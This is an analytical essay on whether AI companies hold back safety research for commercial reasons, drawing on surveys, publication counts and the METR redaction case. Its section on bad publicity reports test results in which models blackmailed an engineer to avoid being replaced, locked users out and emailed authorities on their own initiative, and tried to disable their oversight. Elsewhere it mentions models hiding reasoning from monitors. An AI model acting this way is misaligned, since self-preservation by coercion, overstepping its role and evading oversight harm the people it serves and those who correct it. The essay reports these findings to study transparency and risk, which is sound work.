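| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 |

Almost all of the overall rise in public concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar. The change since 2025 is small enough to be sampling error. Concern has kept rising only among adults under 30.

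A company that had been waiting since 2023 for the public to become more worried would have gained very little. If credit for safety work grew in proportion to the share of worried adults, a company that waited from June 2025 to June 2026 would have needed to be more than 96% sure of staying first to gain from waiting, even if the public remembered nothing. Concern rose much more between 2021 and 2023, but a company that waited through those two years would still have needed a 71% chance of staying first. Public credit may not follow the polls this closely. A serious accident could change opinion in a week, and a company with an unpublished remedy would then get enormous attention for it, some of it critical.

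The question also covers much more than safety. People who answer "more concerned" may be thinking of jobs, since 71% of adults in the 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A fix for reward hacking would not reassure them, and might make AI more capable of doing their work.

### What customers will pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they typed.

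Zou also ran an experiment in which each person chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and three features, so Zou could estimate how much each feature was worth to users.

| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

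People chose between hypothetical plans, and they may pay less when the money is real. The experiment covered privacy and advertising, and did not test demand for a model less likely to deceive users or help a terrorist. The feature people valued most may even conflict with safety, because a developer investigating suspected misuse will sometimes want a person to read the conversation.

An older experiment, *Consumers are willing to pay a price*, found that people would pay for a personal AI assistant that could explain itself but not for one that used less energy. That fits the view of richbc's reader that customers mainly pay for benefits to themselves, since an explanation helps the user but lower emissions help everyone.

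Zou's results on trust suggest that a reputation for safety doesn't spread far among the general public. Anthropic has published safety research for years, but among people who had heard of its model Claude and didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini. The figure was 76% among Claude's users, though the survey doesn't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

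Some businesses ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An auditor checks the supplier's procedures before issuing one, so a supplier can qualify without publishing anything.

Spending figures don't suggest that safety decides many business purchases. In May 2026 Claude overtook ChatGPT in payments by American businesses that use the expenses company Ramp (Latin Post, *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time*, 2026). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned that the lead might not last because OpenAI's coding agent did the same work more cheaply and switching cost almost nothing. OpenAI objected that the data missed its largest contracts, which customers don't pay by card. Anthropic's quarterly growth later slowed to 45%, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) blamed on disappointing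 models, stronger competition and data retention problems. Neither analyst attributed the changes to model safety.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best natural experiment so far began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

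Many consumers took sides. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT mobile app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day, and on March 2 they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day that week. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily use in the United States was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

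Claude was also gaining customers before the dispute. Card data in The New Consumer (2026) show that spending on it turned upwards around the end of 2025. The app first reached the top ten in Apple's American app store on February 13, which 9to5Mac links to a Super Bowl advert about OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. The number of consumers paying for Claude grew about 75% between January and mid-May, and kept growing after the March spike, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The dispute probably brought in many new users, but nobody knows how many of the paying customers came because of it.

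These customers approved of Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of its models. The refusal required no new technique, and a competitor could have copied it the same day. The episode shows that a company can gain from being seen to have principles, but not that customers want its safety methods or care whether it publishes them.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic also loosened a safety commitment at about the same time, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. Claude still went to the top of the download charts. Few new users are likely to have read the policy, and those who had may have thought the Pentagon issue mattered more.

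The largest customer involved, the government, wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A principled stance can therefore attract consumers but lose a government customer, and neither response gives a developer much reason to publish or withhold a safety method.

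### Bad publicity for candour

Public concern can discourage openness more directly when a company has bad news about its own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described some alarming tests. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. The testers left it few options besides accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

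In other tests, Claude received an instruction such as "take initiative" and then discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. The system card listed this behavior among its "concerning extremes", but many people thought it described how Anthropic wanted Claude to behave.

The BBC and TechCrunch put the blackmail in their headlines. One of richbc's readers had seen many articles vilifying Claude and thought it sad that Anthropic was "punished for being the only organization openly publishing such research". Another replied that the criticism was reasonable, because Anthropic's marketing made the whistleblowing look like an intended feature. A third quoted the system card to show that it wasn't intended. Anthropic was also not quite the only developer publishing such research, since OpenAI's December 2024 system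 card for o1 included an outside group's finding that the model sometimes tried to disable its own oversight.

Other developers' models behaved similarly. In June 2025 Anthropic published a similar blackmail test of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In Anthropic's tests for a joint evaluation with OpenAI that summer, every model tested from either company attempted blackmail at least sometimes. Readers who had concluded in May that Claude was unusually dangerous had mostly learned which company had tested for blackmail.

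The bad press doesn't seem to have put off Claude's keenest users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions around the release of new models, found that Claude 4 was received more favourably than any other release it covered. Users turned against the next version, Claude 4.1, largely because a bug had made it perform worse, and some complained that Anthropic wouldn't admit the problem was continuing. Reddit users are not typical customers, but those in the study cared more about a bug that affected their daily work than about the model's use of blackmail in a fictional office scenario.

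Anthropic also kept reporting such problems after the coverage. It published the comparison of 16 models a month later, and in 2026 it began issuing risk reports every three to six months, which it says go beyond its system cards. But Anthropic is only one company, and it was already unusually open, so its response doesn't show how others reacted. A competitor that saw the headlines might have decided not to run the same test, and outsiders wouldn't know.

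Selling shares may put more pressure on this openness. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that warnings about human extinction from Anthropic's own staff were overshadowing its plans to go public. Nolan thought the risk disclosures in the share filing might be the wildest any company had made, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a share filing, so even very frank warnings in one are weak evidence that a company is being open by choice.

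The Claude 4 case is much more relevant to publishing problems than to publishing solutions. News coverage of a model's blackmail can make its developer look bad, but a paper explaining how to stop the blackmail would make the developer look competent. Fear of bad publicity can therefore lead companies to keep an embarrassing test private, but it gives them little reason to hide a remedy. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee told richbc that policy research was much harder to publish when it described a problem without a solution.

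A convincing paper about a remedy usually has to show how bad the problem was. A developer that had cut its model's blackmail rate from 84% of runs to zero would have to report the 84% figure. If it had never disclosed that figure, it might prefer to delay publishing until a newer model had replaced the one with the embarrassing score. Greater public concern would make the delay more tempting.

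## How do AI developers decide what safety research to publish?

Researchers at AI companies usually need approval to publish and time to write. In 2019, OpenAI recommended that developers be more open about how they make publication decisions. But much of what outsiders know about those decisions still comes from current and former employees, who each saw only part of a company and often spoke anonymously.

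### OpenAI

OpenAI's stated policy is in its charter, a 2018 statement of principles that was still on its website in June 2026. At the time of writing the charter, OpenAI published most of its research. It expected that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This was only a forecast, but the charter also commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to driving "the broad adoption of such research across the ...". Keeping an effective safety method private is hard to reconcile with that commitment, because other developers can hardly adopt a method they can't read about. However, OpenAI didn't specify when it would share its research or in how much detail.

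In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles, none of which mentions publishing research. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but the companies could do that in private. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the new list doesn't mention OpenAI's 2018 charter, so we can't tell whether publishing was left out deliberately. A researcher arguing for the release of a safety paper could still make a stronger case from the charter.

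People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, that most of their work was unpublished, and that the company "really should do more to get it out there". French-Owen saw more work on practical risks, such as self-harm, hate speech and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites French-Owen's account alongside a comment by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published", where x-risk means risks to humanity's survival.

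Both could be right. Suppose OpenAI had 90 safety projects on practical risks and 10 on extreme risks, and published 20 of the first group and eight of the second. It would have published 80% of its work on extreme risks but left 72% of all its safety work unpublished. Gao did say that the unpublished work was mostly on practical risks. A commercial motive is also most plausible for that work, because business customers pay for an agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email. But Gao's explanation was that OpenAI rewards people more for getting safeguards into products than for writing papers.

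Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Gao did not, but warned that this might not be typical, since Gao was unusually willing to ignore such pressure and had heard from trusted people that OpenAI had probably blocked others.

Two anonymous former employees also spoke to richbc. One, a policy researcher, said approval had become harder to get over the past few years. The other, a former member of the technical staff, said the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, so this second account may describe an earlier, more open period. None of these people described OpenAI keeping a safety method from competitors. Adler's experience suggests that the company was concerned about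 its image, and French-Owen gave no reason.

### Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

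The motive is better documented at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially careful about papers that might help competitors, or that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One former scientist complained that it "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

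These details all come from one newspaper investigation, which other outlets repeated and which covered AI research in general. The embargo's effect on safety methods depends on which papers managers call strategic. An interpretability paper with no obvious commercial use might escape it, whereas a paper on how to prevent reward hacking seems to be the kind it is meant to cover. The embargo didn't stop all safety publications, since Google DeepMind released a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety in the same month.

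In August 2025, a group of 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it had already released (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The delay kept test results from the public, but it doesn't show that the company was withholding a safety method.

Google DeepMind's research has changed further since then. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling the laboratory's research strategy and had, within a year, reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). Changes like this can reduce publication without any new rule if the people who used to write papers now do other work.

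### Anthropic

Anthropic's employees describe the most permissive policy of the three. A prominent member of its technical staff told richbc in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher similarly said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

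After the 2023 conversation, richbc had the impression that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the good a paper would do against dual-use risks and the commercial cost, and leaning towards publication. The employee had stated a slightly different policy, that Anthropic publishes safety research even when it hurts commercially. Under that policy, the size of the loss shouldn't matter. If Anthropic instead weighs the loss against the benefits, a big enough loss can stop a paper, and the most valuable methods are the most likely to be withheld. Both accounts are friendly and come from people who worked there, so they aren't enough to establish which description is right.

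More recently, Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't make public everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some "is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Instead, it gives outside evaluators access and lets them report their conclusions. The statement is about information in general, not research papers specifically, but a method for training a safer model is also training information.

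METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, was the first evaluator to receive access like an employee's. Earlier in the year, it had run a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the conclusions. They were therefore willing to let an outsider publish evidence about dangers in their own systems, though publishing their methods would give competitors more than publishing this evidence did.

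Published work matters because developers have few other ways to learn from each other. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay by a METR employee, Cotra (2026) explains that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers therefore study rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how they train and monitor their models. According to Cotra, these documents usually lack the practical details that would be most useful. A reviewer who approves a paper but asks for the training details to be removed may therefore withhold most of what a competitor needs.

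### Reasons that are not commercial

Some safety research may go unpublished because writing it up takes effort. A company may set a high bar for its papers to protect its reputation, which makes each one slower to write. It may also want to get a method working in its own models before explaining it to others. richbc suggests letting researchers publish short, tentative notes instead of full papers. Even an organization that favours openness can struggle with the work of publishing. Cotra wrote that METR aimed to share as much evidence as possible from an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but METR left out its prompts and code.

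Lack of time is a real reason that safety methods go unpublished, though competition can contribute to the shortage. Managers decide how many weeks a safety team may spend on writing, and a company racing to release its next model will allow fewer. Competition can therefore keep a method unpublished even if nobody at the company wants it kept secret.

Some safety research could help attackers if published, including working tricks for getting past safeguards and some of the material used to build defences. To train a filter against biological weapons, for instance, a developer may need examples of the questions and answers it wants to block. It can usually describe the filter's design without releasing those examples. If it withholds the design too, the danger explains only part of the secrecy.

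Publishing a dual-use finding can help every developer build more capable AI. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly therefore has a reason to withhold it from all other developers, including those that don't compete for the same customers. richbc accepts that withholding this work is often right, but notes that a company may still want to use the capability gain itself.

A first experiment may appear to show that a model is plotting against its users when it has only misunderstood the instructions. If companies raise too many false alarms, people may ignore a real one. That risk justifies a short delay while the team runs more tests, but it is a poor reason to withhold a result for a year, or to hold back a worrying result while quickly publishing a reassuring one from an equally small experiment.

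Publishing safety research could affect future models, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, including research on AI misbehaviour. A model trained on many claims that AI systems deceive people might become more likely to do so. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Publication could also spoil a test. Some experiments let a model write out its reasoning in a place that appears private, and a later model trained on a description of the experiment might leave its real reasoning out.

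Turner suggests filtering such papers out of the training data. A developer can do this for its own models, but it can't be sure that competitors will. Keeping the papers secret would work even if competitors didn't filter, but it would also keep the research from everyone who might use it. richbc doubts that the risk outweighs the benefits of publishing. The risk is also no reason for a developer to refuse to show the work privately to a rival's safety team.

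### The redactions in METR's assessment

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic provided figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

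METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about which was most likely.

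The redacted material is mainly evidence about the speed of progress, and nobody has suggested that it included a finished safety method. The case is useful because Anthropic gave a written reason, which developers rarely do, and because the same reason would apply to many dual-use safety methods. For example, a company could truthfully say that publishing a way to prevent reward hacking would accelerate other developers.

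Anthropic has a respectable argument for withholding some research. In September 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, called for companies to slow down, arguing that AI was advancing too fast to control. If Anthropic found how to divide its computing power between two stages of training to get the most improvement for the money, a rival that learned the proportions could skip months of expensive experiments, and the whole industry would move faster. Anyone who shares Amodei's worry should want that information kept private.

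Anthropic's shareholders should want the figures redacted too, because a rival with those figures would also have a better product to sell. Redaction both slows competitors and protects sales, so we can infer almost nothing from the redaction alone about which purpose mattered more. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, acknowledged the commercial side when explaining the redactions to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers.

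The people deciding may also not distinguish between the two purposes. An executive who sincerely believes that the company is more careful than its competitors will think that its lead makes the world safer, and so will see protecting that lead as a safety measure. The executive may be right, but every developer has reason to think itself more careful than its competitors, and they can't all be correct.

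Whatever the reason for this secrecy, it keeps useful information from the public. Mowshowitz noted that the redactions included Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. That analysis would be valuable to governments deciding how urgently to act, but also to competitors deciding where to invest. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

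### Telling the motives apart

If both motives would lead a developer to the same decision, an observer has to look for situations where they would lead to different behaviour. Useful evidence can include whether the developer shares the method privately, whether it releases the method later, and whether its stated reason matches what it withheld.

| What to look at | A developer that mainly fears harm | A developer that mainly protects its lead |
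|---|---|---|
| Private sharing | Shows the work to officials, and to rivals if it would make their models safer without making them more capable | Shares little, or only with companies that have something to trade |
| Later release | Publishes once the danger has passed | Publishes once rivals have caught up |
| Stated reason | Removes only the dangerous details | Also removes harmless material that is valuable or embarrassing |

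A developer that fears speeding up its rivals won't privately share its methods with them, so a refusal to share with rivals is informative only for methods that improve safety and little else. Even then it is weak evidence, given the legal and social obstacles that Cotra described. A refusal to share with a government is more informative, because government bodies such as parliamentary committees don't train models.

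In White's letter, Anthropic declined to give the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognized the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee (Byrne, 2026). He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

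Invented numbers can illustrate how much the answer to a confidential request could reveal. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be mainly public-spirited or mainly self-interested. If a public-spirited company would redact such figures 90% of the time and a self-interested one 95%, the redactions raise the probability of self-interest only from 50% to 51%. Suppose also that a self-interested company would refuse a confidential request 70% of the time, while a public-spirited one would refuse 30% of the time because it might fear a leak. A refusal would then raise the probability of self-interest from 51% to 71%, and agreement would lower it to 31%.

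Those figures depend on how well the committee keeps secrets. Anthropic might reasonably trust METR's researchers more than politicians and their staff. If so, it could offer a supervised reading or a briefing for a few members, and the offer would be some evidence of good faith.

A developer may delay publishing research until it is no longer dangerous or no longer commercially valuable, and these often happen at different times. A method for breaking a retired chatbot has no commercial value to the chatbot's maker, but may still work on other models. Publishing a defence is usually not dangerous, which makes Google DeepMind's embargo look more commercial than protective. The embargo's length is also fixed, although a security flaw might take anywhere from a week to two years to repair. A fixed period could simply be easier to administer, but the scientists' accounts of caution about helping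 competitors also suggest a commercial motive.

We would learn less about Anthropic's motives from a later release in the METR case. Once every developer knows how to achieve the same acceleration, the redacted figures will neither speed up competitors nor give Anthropic an advantage. Publishing them then would fit both explanations. If Anthropic still withheld them, it would have to have another reason, such as embarrassment or fear of lawsuits.

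Anthropic's stated reason for withholding information fits figures on training and computing power fairly well. The company has also been less restrictive about material that was potentially embarrassing but less useful to a competitor. For example, it had the right to veto or redact METR's review of how it assessed the risk of its models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed. This supports Anthropic's explanation only modestly, because the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there were probably fewer technical secrets to remove.

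That reason explains another omission much less well. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Knowing that the true figure might be slightly above two would not show a competitor how to speed up its own research. Anthropic evidently agreed by November, since it let METR publish the comparison.

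The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy included an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. A company near such a threshold has a reason to state firmly that it is below it. The public version may also just be a shortened form of an uncertain passage, and nothing in METR's review shows an intent to mislead.

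Only someone who has read both the public and private versions can compare them, which is a good reason to give evaluators the private one. METR could say which of its conclusions rested on redacted evidence. It would help outsiders further if evaluators could also say whether the company's stated reason for each redaction seemed to apply.

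## What do publication counts show?

If developers withhold safety methods for commercial reasons, they should publish a smaller share of the safety work that would win customers or help them comply with expected regulation than of their other safety work. They should also publish a smaller share overall as competition increases. For example, they should be less likely to publish a fix for reward hacking than a paper on the distant future of AI, and less likely to publish that fix in 2026 than in 2022.

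Several groups have counted what companies publish. The counts allow only a rough check on both predictions, because nobody outside the companies knows how much work they left unpublished.

### Which topics companies publish on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if the company's website linked to it, or if its title contained a relevant term and its first author worked at the company. The survey put each paper in the category that fitted it best. It also assessed what each kind of research does for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

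| Kind of research | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that break the law | Very large |
| Interpretability | 19 | Mainly helps hiring | Could help with rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them | Indirect, perhaps large |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Fewer public failures | May be required for high-risk uses | Opens up high-stakes uses |
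| Safety tests | 9 | Supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | Increasingly required | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Small for now | Little | May make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | Large |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Could alarm people | Could invite new rules and lawsuits | Small |
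| Controlling models that may be hostile | 0 | Mainly among experts | None known | Small |

Of the remaining four papers, two are on making models forget dangerous knowledge and two are on fundamentally safer designs. The survey found no papers on how AI systems interact with each other.

Human feedback, which is used to improve chatbots, is the most commercially useful category in the table. Companies published more on it than on anything else, 39% of the total, which is evidence against the view that they hide whatever is most valuable.

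But a useful method also gives a company more reason to do the research. Companies may have withheld much of their work on human feedback and still published more on it than on anything else. The category also ranges from techniques that were already in products to speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. A company could publish mostly on debate, withhold its practical improvements, and still appear very open about human feedback.

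The count for honesty is more consistent with secrecy. The survey found only three papers on honesty, although it says honest models would be very valuable to companies. It warns that companies might not publish future honesty research because of that value. It also describes robustness research as especially likely to stay unpublished, because the details could help attackers.

According to the survey, a company might worry that progress in interpretability would lead to burdensome rules that depend on it, or might want a lead in interpretability because it expects such rules anyway. Companies still published a fair amount on interpretability, though most of it came from Anthropic and may reflect that company's history more than a general incentive.

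The count of only one paper on models built to misbehave fits the fear of regulation better, since such models could give legislators evidence that AI systems can deceive people. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the survey, objected that this fear depends on what a company expects to find. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, the result would weaken the case for new rules.

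Another comment there shows how much these counts depend on the search. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote that the survey had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers and had counted almost any training paper that mentioned alignment as work on human feedback. One of the survey's authors replied that the missing papers had none of the chosen keywords in their titles and were not linked from the company's website, and that adding them by hand would have treated the companies inconsistently. Both of Conmy's criticisms suggest that the real gap between human feedback and interpretability was smaller than 31 to 19.

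### Comparing companies with other researchers

University researchers don't sell AI models, so their choice of topics is a rough standard to compare developers against. A 2026 tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of these, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, so most of the safety papers come from elsewhere.

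| Topic | Three companies, 2022–24 | Three conferences, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness, including attacks by testers | 13% | 25% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |

Companies published relatively more on human feedback and safety tests than the conferences did. Human feedback has the most commercial value, and regulators increasingly require safety tests. If commercial and regulatory value led companies to keep research secret, they should have published relatively less on these two subjects. They did publish relatively less on robustness, but an obvious alternative explanation is that publishing this research could help attackers.

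However, the categories match only loosely. The conference figures for human feedback and robustness each combine two of the tracker's categories, and the two columns cover different years. University researchers also choose topics they can study without very large models. The conference counts exclude preprints, company reports and blog posts, where developers publish much of their work.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made a fairer comparison by applying the same method to five companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They split credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

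They were most concerned about what happens once a product is in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities'. The gap varied widely by subject.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
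| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies came closest to matching the universities in publishing on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors that paying customers notice immediately. As with human feedback, they were relatively open about a problem whose solution would help them sell their products.

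Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the other subjects because research on them could reduce sales or help people sue. This explanation seems plausible, but it concerns hiding a product's harms rather than withholding safety methods. The counts are also small and come from keyword searches. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital" or "clinician", so the searches would have missed some relevant work.

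### The missing denominator

Both predictions concern the share of completed research projects that companies publish. Publication counts show how many projects companies published, but not how many they completed.

The three companies' 31 papers on human feedback and 19 on interpretability don't show what share of their work they published in each area. If they completed 155 projects on human feedback and 25 on interpretability, they would have published 20% of the commercially valuable human feedback work and 76% of the interpretability work, as the secrecy argument predicts. If they instead completed 40 projects on human feedback and 38 on interpretability, they would have published 78% of the human feedback work and only 50% of the interpretability work.

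*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used companies' incentives to guess where unpublished work, which publication counts miss, might be. This makes sense for the paper's main purpose of helping governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies were already doing. But the guesses can't be evidence that incentives cause secrecy, because they are based on that assumption.

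The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades nine AI companies, also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose. The Institute counted no safety papers from the Chinese developer Z.ai and found no public plan for monitoring the models it uses internally. But in the Institute's survey, Z.ai reported safeguards that a publication count would miss. It said that it checks all internal use for abnormal activity and automatically edits or replaces suspicious outputs.

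We can sometimes tell from a product that a company has done unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, and two of those were about Google's advertising. Yet AI companies run filters on their chatbots, and somebody had to design, train and test those filters. We can therefore be fairly sure that companies did much more of this work than they published, but we don't know whether they withheld it to keep it from attackers or competitors, or just thought it too routine to write up.

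### Publishing as competition increased

The conference figures show an enormous rise in safety research during the years when competition between AI companies intensified.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
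| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of AI research depends heavily on how safety is defined. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which included subjects such as algorithmic fairness, put it at about 2% from 2017 to 2022. The conference tracker's narrower definition gives 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. The growth is too large for a change of definition to explain, but it is weak evidence about the companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder, a group that includes the large developers. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the tracker could check had such a link, so most of the growth came from other researchers.

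The Future of Life Institute's count of company papers is more useful here. Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities, but excludes system cards and research aimed at making models more capable.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
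|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

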